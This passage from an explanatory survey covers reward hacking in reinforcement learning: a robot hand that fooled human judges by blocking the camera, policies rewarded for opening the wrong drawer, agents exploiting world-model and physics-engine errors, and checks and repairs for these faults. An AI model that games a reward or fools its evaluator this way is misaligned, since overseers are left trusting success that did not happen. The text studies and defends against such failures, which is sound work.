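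The policy each round started from made a large difference. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option, although it discards whatever the previous policy had learned. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the average true reward in rounds three and four never rose above that of the original policy. Long training had made the policy's answers less varied, so it had few alternatives to learn from. Similarly, after enough updates the circling boat no longer raced, so a corrected reward would have had no racing to reinforce.

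Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies. Performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. A better reward model is therefore not enough to repair a policy damaged by an earlier reward model. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues had guarded against this by training the reward model on the first labels before the agent began to learn from it.

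These results do not refute Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, which describes a policy that continues from round to round and stops each time after a moderate distance. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the policies that continued had already trained well past the peak, and the policies that did best restarted every round, so their distances did not accumulate. The experiments do contradict the hope that every new round will improve the policy as much as the first.

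The process is also not guaranteed to stabilise. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy trained on it, so the next batch of answers may again be unfamiliar. Their models are also very small by current standards. They justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

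### When the judge is fooled

All of these remedies depend on the labels being right. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from the feedback of people who watched it on video. The robot moved its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Gao and colleagues mention a version in which the object was a ball.

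To the judges, this looked like success. Suppose that after the trick appears, the engineers collect 1,000 new comparisons between clips of the hand in front of the ball and clips in which it visibly misses. The judges prefer the former, so the updated reward model learns to reward the trick with more confidence. Like the count of litter falling through the hole in the bin, the updated model would pass a test on fresh on-policy data. Fresh labels correct a reward model that was not trained on the new behaviour, but they don't help here because the judges approve of the trick when they see it.

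Random mistakes are much less harmful than systematic ones. In one experiment by Aouad and colleagues, noise changed about a third of the 300,000 labels, and the true reward still rose with the number of comparisons in much the same pattern. Random errors partly cancel out. A camera angle that hides the gap between hand and ball misleads every judge in the same direction, so adding judges or labels does not help.

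The simulated studies by Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues could not have detected this failure, because they define the true reward as the score of the model that gives the labels, so the judge is never wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and cite the robot hand as an example of labels that differ from what people want. They also expect that their curves may not hold if future models can deliberately manipulate the reward model. The robot hand's failure did not require that ability, because training rewards whatever looks right to the judges, even if the agent has no concept of a judge.

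A reward model trained on human judgments is limited by what people can see, even when nothing misleads them. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for using too much force at the joints from their simulated robots' original rewards because a person watching a clip cannot see the force. They also told contractors to judge only events they had witnessed in the clip, which keeps labels consistent but prevents contractors from acting on suspicions about anything out of view.

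OpenAI dealt with the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. This changed what the judges could see rather than how many clips they labelled. The lines addressed one illusion. A hand that touched the ball without holding it might require a different cue, or a check that does not depend on the picture, such as raising the hand and measuring the weight it lifts.

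## Robots rewarded by a learned judge of camera images

The people who approved of the robot hand in front of the ball were rating video clips, but a robot that learns by trial and error may take tens of thousands of steps, far more than anyone can rate. Many robotics teams therefore train a neural network to score the camera images. Writing the reward by hand is awkward when the robot has only a camera. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions thermal cameras for tracking liquids and accelerometers for telling whether a door is open, which engineers added to compute a reward. A new task usually needs its own equipment. A network that scores images removes this work, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

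### Success classifiers and the images that fool them

The simplest learned judge is a success classifier. Engineers collect images of the finished task and images of other situations, then train a network to estimate the probability p that an image shows success. The reward is log p, which is 0 when p is 1, about −0.7 when p is 0.5 and about −4.6 when p is 0.01. Singh and colleagues point out that log p often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so it also rewards partial progress.

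The classifier has learned only from the images the engineers supplied. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, which presents a software package for training real robots, warn that a policy can find states to which the classifier wrongly assigns a high probability of success. According to Singh and colleagues, the severity of the problem depends mostly on the examples of failure, and only examples covering every state the robot could reach would rule it out. The reward function stays fixed here, as it did in the endless Pong rallies.

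Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, tested a fixed classifier in simulation, using states visited by a randomly acting policy as its examples of failure. On one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away. After training on the classifier's score, it ended up 2.71 m from the goal on average. Random movement seldom takes such a robot far, so the classifier had probably learned little about the states that a half-trained policy reaches. The robot's failure alone doesn't prove that the policy was fooling the classifier, because a score that gives too little guidance could have the same result.

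### Training the classifier against the policy

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, takes its examples of failure from the policy itself:

1. Engineers collect examples of success.
2. The policy runs, and the software stores the states it visits.
3. The classifier trains to tell the examples from the stored states, all of which count as failures.
4. The policy trains on the classifier's new scores.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

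If the policy produces an image that the classifier mistakes for success, the next round of training uses that image as an example of failure, and its score falls. The classifier changes, as a reward model does when engineers retrain it on new labels, but nobody has to supply the labels. *SERL* compares the process to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

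Once the robot begins to succeed, its successes also count as failures. This need not ruin the classifier, because the same kind of image still appears among the examples of success. Let q(x) be how often image x occurs among those examples, and π(x) how often it occurs in the policy's rollouts. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both does best by giving

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + π(x)).

Suppose, for simplicity, that 20% of rollouts end in one identical image of success and 5% end in one identical image of a trick that looks like success to an untrained classifier. Success gets a score of 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83, and the trick gets 0/(0 + 0.05), or 0. If the policy later succeeds every time, the score for success falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, because the policy's images now match the examples, but it is still higher than the score for any image that never appears among the examples.

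VICE also compensates for the fall from 0.83 to 0.5. Its classifier has the fixed form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The software already knows this probability, so the network only has to learn p. In the example, p equals 1 for success in both cases, and the change in the classifier's output comes entirely from π. (The example counts whole outcomes, whereas VICE uses the probabilities of single actions.) The policy's reward is

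log D − log(1 − D) = log p(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The first term rewards resemblance to the examples, and the second gives a bonus for less likely actions, which keeps the behaviour varied.

All this assumes that a new success resembles the examples. With few examples, a flexible network could memorise them and classify every other image as a failure, including images of real successes. More examples reduce this overfitting. Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000 examples per task.

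The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better. The last column is for policies that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object to a goal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

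VICE did better than the fixed classifier on every task. On two tasks it also did better than the true signal, which gives no guidance until the robot reaches the goal. The crawling robot's results with the true signal varied widely between runs, so the pushing task is better evidence that VICE can do better than the true signal.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to real robots, where collecting thousands of examples and millions of steps is impractical. At fixed intervals, their software selects the state that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last query, and a person labels it as a success or failure. They also tried querying the states on which the classifier was least certain, a common choice when labels are hard to get, but this worked poorly. Training on the classifier's score pushes the policy toward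 high-scoring states, so the false successes that matter are among them.

When questions are used without VICE, the classifier starts with labelled examples and learns from both "yes" and "no" answers, so the person can reject an exploit directly. The combined method keeps only the "yes" answers, because it already treats every state the policy visits as a failure. The person's answers then add examples of success from situations the robot actually reaches, which makes it harder for the classifier to do well by memorising the original examples.

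A robot arm learned three tasks from camera images alone. Training for each task began with 80 images of success and took between one and a half and four hours. A person answered 25 to 75 questions per task, fewer than one for every 200 steps.

| Success over 10 trials | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
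| Draping a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The combined method succeeded in every trial, while the fixed classifier led only to failures. The two partial methods swapped places between the mug and the book, and ten trials per policy are too few to rank them. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, the combined method again did best on the two harder tasks.

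Asking a person also brings back the problem of the hand in front of the ball. VICE alone would label that image a failure, as it does every image the policy produces. If the person answers "yes", the image is added to the examples of success, and the classifier learns to reward putting the hand there.

### General-purpose judges

A success classifier works for one task, so engineers need new examples for each new task. A vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text, can instead score frames from a rollout against a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer".

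In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) present evidence in favour of such judges. They adapted a vision-language model to predict rewards from video and trained policies on its predictions for three simulated tasks. Predictions of progress, including a version on a scale from 1 to 5, worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but predictions of plain success or failure worked much worse. Among reward models taken from different stages of training, those that were more accurate on held-out rollouts tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

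Lee and colleagues then trained two RoboReward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 45,000 scored episodes from real robots. Most existing robot recordings show successes, so the team made failures from them by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. The two models ranked first and fourth of 22 on a benchmark built from the same collections of recordings. On a real robot, training with rewards from the larger model led to more successes than training with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model, and came closer to the results of training with human-provided rewards.

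Specialised training also makes scores less sensitive to the wording of the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score the same robot videos with reworded instructions. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, some general-purpose models gave more than half of the videos both a passing and a failing score. The smaller RoboReward model did so for 9% of the videos and the larger for 11%.

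However, consistent scores can still be wrong. A model whose scores did not depend on which drawer the instruction named could give the same score to every rewording of "open the middle drawer".

Robometer, a rival reward model, estimates both progress and the probability of success. Its developers reported that RoboReward gave high scores to rollouts in which the robot handled the wrong object, and that these scoring mistakes reinforced the wrong behaviour during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and shows that Robometer makes the same kind of mistake.

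### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*'s main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. If the rollout fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further, it counts as a wrong-object failure. The researchers determine these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions. Robometer receives only eight camera frames and the instruction, and the reward is its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Robometer stays frozen, so training changes only the policy.

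The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. In 512 test rollouts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Each training run then collected 5,040 new rollouts. Comparison runs trained on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
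|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the 1.6-point rise in wrong-drawer failures under the completion signal may be due to chance. The other increases are much larger than those margins. All the runs in the table started from the same policy on the same task, so the difference must come from the reward.

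Robometer's published recipe penalizes the policy for every step, rewards predicted progress, and ends the rollout once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, Luo and colleagues found that this threshold would have stopped 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It would also have stopped the failures earlier on average, so they would have received fewer step penalties.

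The success figures overstate how well the robot behaved, because a rollout that opens both drawers counts as a success. Across eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10 points, and about half of that gain came from rollouts that also opened the upper drawer. Under the completion signal, about a quarter of the gain came from such rollouts.

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm facing a cabinet that matched the simulated one.

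| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials, so the wrong-drawer figures correspond to 10, 29 and 12 failures. The gap between the two trained policies is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25, so its direction is more certain than its size. Each of the three Robometer runs opened the wrong drawer at least 9 times in 40 trials, while none of the three completion runs did so more than 5 times. The experiment shows that the fault carries over from simulation to a real arm, but it doesn't test what would happen if the arm itself trained on Robometer's scores.

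### Why the usual checks passed

Before using a reward model, engineers commonly check that it separates successes from failures. They usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone.

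The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. Robometer's AUROC against the latter was 0.914. The average is therefore

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

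The researchers scored a larger set of the same drawer videos again with different instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. Under "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. Under "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected whether the task was to open a drawer but depended little on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward had the same fault, although its training data included videos paired with slightly wrong instructions.

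The policy also succeeded more often after training, which is the other common check. Successes and wrong-drawer failures can increase together, because both can replace rollouts in which the arm achieves little. Luo and colleagues counted such replacements in a separate study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, by comparing rollouts from the same random seeds before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures.

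*RoboReward* reports a correlation of 0.83 between reward model accuracy and policy performance, so a reward model that is more accurate on average may well produce more successes. But neither average accuracy nor the success rate shows what kinds of failure remain, and a robot that opens the wrong drawer may do more harm than one that stops before reaching a drawer.

### Mostly old failures made more common

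The wrong-drawer failures already made up 14% of the starting policy's rollouts, so 20 labelled rollouts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. In the earlier example, the robot's exploit was rare, and labelled rollouts from the starting policy would probably have missed it. Here the failures were common enough to find, but the overall AUROC hid the mistake because it averaged over all the rollouts.

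Under the reweighting formula for training with a KL penalty, a kind of outcome becomes more common at first if its average score is higher than the average over all rollouts. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The formula therefore predicts that wrong-drawer failures will at first become more common along with successes, even though the failures score slightly lower.

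To see how much reweighting could explain, *CriticHack* reweighted the 512 starting rollouts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. The measured rises over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2, so reweighting accounts for nearly all of the first change and about 70% of the second. *CriticHack* acknowledges that training also creates new behaviour, which the formula leaves out. For the completion signal, the same calculation predicted a fall of 2.5 points in wrong-drawer failures, but training produced a small rise.

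Another experiment in *CriticHack* comes closer to pure reweighting. The policies turn random noise into movements, so the researchers froze the network and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. The selector could change how often the arm made each kind of movement but could not add new ones. With each of the five selectors trained on Robometer for the drawer task, the arm opened the wrong drawer more often. In one case, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

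Successes fell there because the selector had concentrated on the highest-scoring movements, and more of those opened the wrong drawer than the right one. Gentler training replaces low-scoring failures with some movements that open the right drawer and some that open the wrong one, so the success rate can rise before overoptimisation lowers it.

The average score that an outcome must exceed to be reinforced also changes as a policy improves. Suppose a policy succeeded in 90% of rollouts, opened the wrong drawer in 5% and failed in some other way in 5%. If the average score for each outcome stayed the same, the overall average would be about 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 for the wrong drawer, so a little more training would no longer favour that failure. The drawer policies began with success rates of 17% and 23%, so the experiments provide little evidence about policies that already work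 well.

### A check before training

The same rule gives engineers a test they can run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

In *CriticHack*, the check needed 120 to 512 labelled rollouts, while a single training run used 5,040. On a physical robot, a person can label rollouts by watching videos, as the researchers did for the 120 hardware trials of the starting policy. Robometer gave average scores of 0.59 on wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 on successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning on real images too.

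The last step requires engineers to know which rollouts compete. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other rollout. But in a second task, where the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby, stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. This was because the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the researchers swapped the two cubes, they largely swapped which one it stacked.

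Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the lower of the two positions in the camera image. When a nearly red decoy was in the lower position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would make decoy stacks more common. They predicted no increase when the target was in the lower position. They also predicted none for a third arrangement, in which the target was in the upper position and the decoys were a mix of nearly red and blue. Robometer scored blue decoys very low, and the policy's preference did not depend on the decoy's colour, so on balance the scores favoured the target's position.

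| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in upper position, nearly red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in lower position, nearly red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in upper position, nearly red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

This is the most persuasive evidence for the rule, because the researchers fixed each prediction before training and two of the three arrangements differ only in where the cubes lie. It also supports learned rewards, because training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84% in the two arrangements without an increase.

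The check could also easily have gone wrong. With the target in the lower position, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all rollouts, so engineers who used the drawer task's comparison would have rejected a reward model that worked well. To choose the right comparison, they would have had to study how the policy selects a cube.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of policy, task and reward, and it was right each time. However, they made two of the predictions after training, both for Robometer on the drawer task. The nine cases are also not independent, since they involve only two simulated tasks and several share a starting policy. The check can detect only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. It would miss an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts.

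### Correcting the score

If the check fails, the reward itself has to change, because training more gently is not enough. In the study with the different starting policy, wrong-drawer failures became more common with each checkpoint, so stopping early would have reduced both the harm and the benefit.

One repair is to return to a success classifier. Luo and colleagues trained a small one for the same policy on 384 labelled rollouts. Three quarters of the rollouts came from policies in earlier experiments, including some trained on learned rewards, so the failures resembled those of a trained policy. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's estimate raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. But the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so the general-purpose judge added no measurable benefit once there were labels for this task.

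The other repair needs no labels. After each simulated rollout, the software moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position and renders the camera frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, so the rollout gets no credit for moving it. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes hardly changed.

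Training on the altered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. Training on the completion signal produced almost the same changes. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the policies trained on altered frames opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials. The benefit came from resetting the objects, since rendering the frames again without resetting them did not help.

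A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 rollouts, but in 85 of those it also nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 rollouts.

Re-rendering requires a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction names, so it cannot correct the score of a video from a real robot. A simulator that records every object's position can often measure success directly, so engineers may not need a learned judge. The method is most useful when success is hard to define in code but the relevant objects are easy to list. Re-rendering also hides side effects from the reward model. A policy that opened both drawers would get the same score as one that opened only the middle drawer, so the reward would not penalize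 opening the upper one.

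## Policies trained inside simulators and learned world models

Robometer gave credit for opening the wrong drawer, but the simulator in those experiments correctly recorded which drawer had moved. A simulator can also get the consequences of an action wrong, for example by predicting that a cup stays in a gripper when a real cup would fall. Even if the reward is exactly what the designer wants, such as one point for a held cup, the policy will then earn it for something that could not happen.

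Engineers write some simulators by hand, from the equations of physics or the rules of a game. A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. It predicts what will happen after a given action in the current situation. A policy can train inside it by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the predicted result. These runs, called imagined rollouts, are useful because they take few resources and cannot break a robot.

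### Monsters that never fire

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent this way on a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task. They proceeded as follows:

1. A policy that acted at random played 10,000 rollouts of the real game.
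2. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current numbers, the action and its own memory of the rollout.
4. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers trained inside these predictions to survive as long as possible.
5. The finished controller played the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some imagined rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Movement has no such effect in the real game. The controller also received the second network's memory as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to seeing the game engine's internal state, and think it made the predictions easier to manipulate.

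The second network predicts a probability for each possible continuation, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draws are, and raising it makes unlikely continuations come up more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
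|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on a public leaderboard | | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect inside the model and no better than random play outside it. At τ = 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so a high score required no clever exploit. For example, suppose the model gives a 1% chance at each step that a monster fires. The usual temperature rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the chance drops to 0.01%, so about four in five full-length rollouts would contain no shot. At τ = 0.1 it is practically zero, and at τ = 1.3 it rises to 2.8%.

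More randomness also makes an exploit of the model less reliable. A sequence of movements that suppresses fireballs works only if the model responds to it in much the same way each time, and random draws disrupt that consistency. The controller then earns more by learning to dodge. At τ = 1.15, the model's fireballs were harder to dodge than the real game's, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model.

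At τ = 1.30, the imagined game was too hard. The agent could die from bad luck whatever it did, so its score was a weaker guide to which actions were good. The resulting controller played more cautiously and varied less between rollouts, but its average score in the real game fell to 753.

The score inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a designer who could see only that score would have chosen the controller that performed worst in the real game. Finding the best temperature required testing controllers there.

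### Why training finds the model's mistakes

Let J_model(π) be the expected return of policy π inside the world model and J_real(π) its expected return in the real environment. Then

J_model(π) = J_real(π) + e(π),

where e(π) is the model's error about that policy. Training raises the sum, and it makes no difference to the algorithm which part goes up. Errors that favour the policy attract it. If the model instead wrongly predicts that a useful move is fatal, the policy avoids the move and loses some performance, but the error does not come to dominate the imagined rollouts.

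A policy can most easily find errors in its favour where the model had little training data. In Doom, random play lasted 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained very little data from beyond step 1,000. A controller that survives that long in the model is probably in situations where the network's predictions are unreliable. Ha and Schmidhuber say that such exploits usually work by visiting states far from the training data.

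During this training, only the mix of situations inside the world model changes, while the reward formula, the model itself and the real game stay the same. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which actually hit its targets, the Doom agent survived only in the world model's predictions. Imagined rollouts also produce no new recordings of the real game that could contradict a false prediction.

### Staying close to real data

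One response is to keep imagined rollouts short. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a 5-step rollout goes wrong about 5% of the time and a 200-step rollout about 87%. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues start each imagined rollout from a state the agent reached in the real environment and continue it for only a few steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy usually trains on a mix of real and imagined steps, with 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one once the model is good enough.

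Janner and colleagues' worst-case analysis suggested that real data from older policies is always preferable to data generated by a learned model under the current policy. They still justified using the model by measuring how well its predictions generalised. In their experiments, the method needed less real data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods.

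Short rollouts still allow exploits that take only a few steps, and the designer must choose the rollout length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that longer rollouts can move further from the real data, and proposes adapting their length to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

Such estimates often come from an ensemble, meaning several world models trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. Where the data is thin, the models tend to disagree. The policy can then train on

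r − λ · u,

where r is the predicted reward, u is a measure of disagreement and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose surviving a step earns 1, and three of five models predict that a fireball will vanish while two predict a hit. The average predicted reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so with λ = 1 the move is worth only 0.11. A dodge that all five models expect to succeed is worth 1. The method MOReL, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes it, instead moves the policy to a state it cannot leave when the prediction is too uncertain.

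Models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they are accurate. The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the recordings lack. Ha and Schmidhuber considered an earlier method that used uncertainty estimates and concluded that the estimates help but do not fully solve the problem.

A third approach is to run the new policy in the real environment, add the recordings to the data and refit the model. If the Doom agent tries to make a real fireball vanish and dies, the model can learn from that failure when it is refitted. Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating this loop for harder tasks, although one round was enough for Doom. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a robotics method that uses the same loop because a fixed simulator fails most often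 in states that a changed policy visits.

Refitting the world model changes the simulator as well as the mix of situations. It also requires running the policy on real equipment, which the world model was meant to reduce, even though the policy may have learned nonsense. The refitted model is then accurate for the policy that collected the data, but the next stage of training changes that policy again.

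### A policy rewarded for the model's errors

Refitting corrects only the mistakes that the policy happens to reach. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a policy for seeking out such mistakes. Its world model was a 1.3-billion-parameter video network that predicted Minecraft scenes from the player's actions. The policy played the real game and received a higher reward when the predicted video differed more from the real one, while a KL penalty discouraged large changes in the policy. The world model then trained on a mixture of these rollouts and human recordings.

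With the weakest penalty, the policy learned to swing the camera around, and late in training it did so at roughly twice the speed seen in the other runs. The swinging kept the world model's prediction error high but taught the model little that was useful for ordinary play. Güzel and colleagues class this as reward hacking because they wanted errors that the model could usefully learn from. The error in these rollouts stayed high even though they kept retraining the model, which could lower the reward for behavior it had already seen.

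Dharna and colleagues report a similar case in which an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for unfamiliar screens. It stayed in the starting town and watched the animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images.

The search for errors improved the Minecraft model when the penalty was two or three times as strong. Güzel and colleagues compared the improved model with one that had the same amount of extra training on rollouts from the unchanged starting policy. On three Minecraft tasks new to both models, the improved model's error in predicted motion was 24.6, against 25.6 for the comparison model. On the hardest tenth of the clips, it was 29.4 against 31.6.

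These gains are modest, and each setting ran only once, so chance may account for part of them. Fewer prediction errors should leave a policy less to exploit, but *PROWL* measured prediction and did not train a policy to perform tasks inside the improved model.

### Can an imperfect model still rank policies correctly?

A world model could be wrong about details and still be safe to train in, provided that it never prefers the worse of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies when this is possible. Let T be the real transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and T′ the learned one. With the reward held fixed, T and T′ are exploitable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

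J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward, with two transition models in place of two reward functions. Their main result also carries over, so on any set that contains a solid region of the policy space, T and T′ are exploitable unless one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. As with rewards, restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this result. The proof again assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable.

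Skalse and colleagues could treat expected return as linear because changing the reward doesn't change a policy's visit counts. Their proof doesn't apply when the transition model changes, because the visit counts then change too. The new proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its return fastest under T and under T′. If the directions differ at any policy in the region, some small change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other. If they agree throughout the region, the rankings must agree for all policies. The same argument works for two reward functions, so Skalse and colleagues' result is a special case.

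The results for finite sets of policies differ more. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for such sets, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that their theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Any two points lie on a line, so the theorem does not apply when the only choices are the racing boat and the circling boat.

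For transition models, even the corrected conditions do not guarantee that a safe imperfect model with a different ranking exists. The counterexample has two states and three policies, which choose the rewarded action in both states, in one, or in neither. Every possible transition model ranks the policies in that order, so no model is exploitable, but none gives a different ranking. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a safe model for other finite sets of policies.

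Small ranking mistakes may not matter, so the paper also asks when both differences in return can exceed some tolerance ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). No two policies can be misranked by more than ε as long as

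1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. With ε = 1, an error of 0.01 permits a horizon of 11 steps, an error of 0.001 about 33 and an error of 0.0001 about 101. Making the model ten times as accurate only about triples the safe horizon. The paper constructs a two-state example that reaches this bound, so no better bound holds in general.

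The bound is hard to use for robots or video because it depends on the worst error anywhere, including in states the policy never visits, and nobody can check every possible image. It also doesn't account for how close a wrong prediction is. If a cup always lands in one spot and the model always predicts a spot 1 mm away, δ is 1. And as with hackable rewards, a misranked pair may never affect training.

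### Bugs in hand-written physics

Agents find errors even in hand-built simulators, whose code engineers can inspect. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. The rewards for hiding and finding worked as intended, but the simulated physics had errors. Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

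Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* notes that an exploit found in software keeps working for a purely digital agent if that software is also where the agent will operate. But a robot that had learned to surf on boxes in simulation would fail on a real floor.

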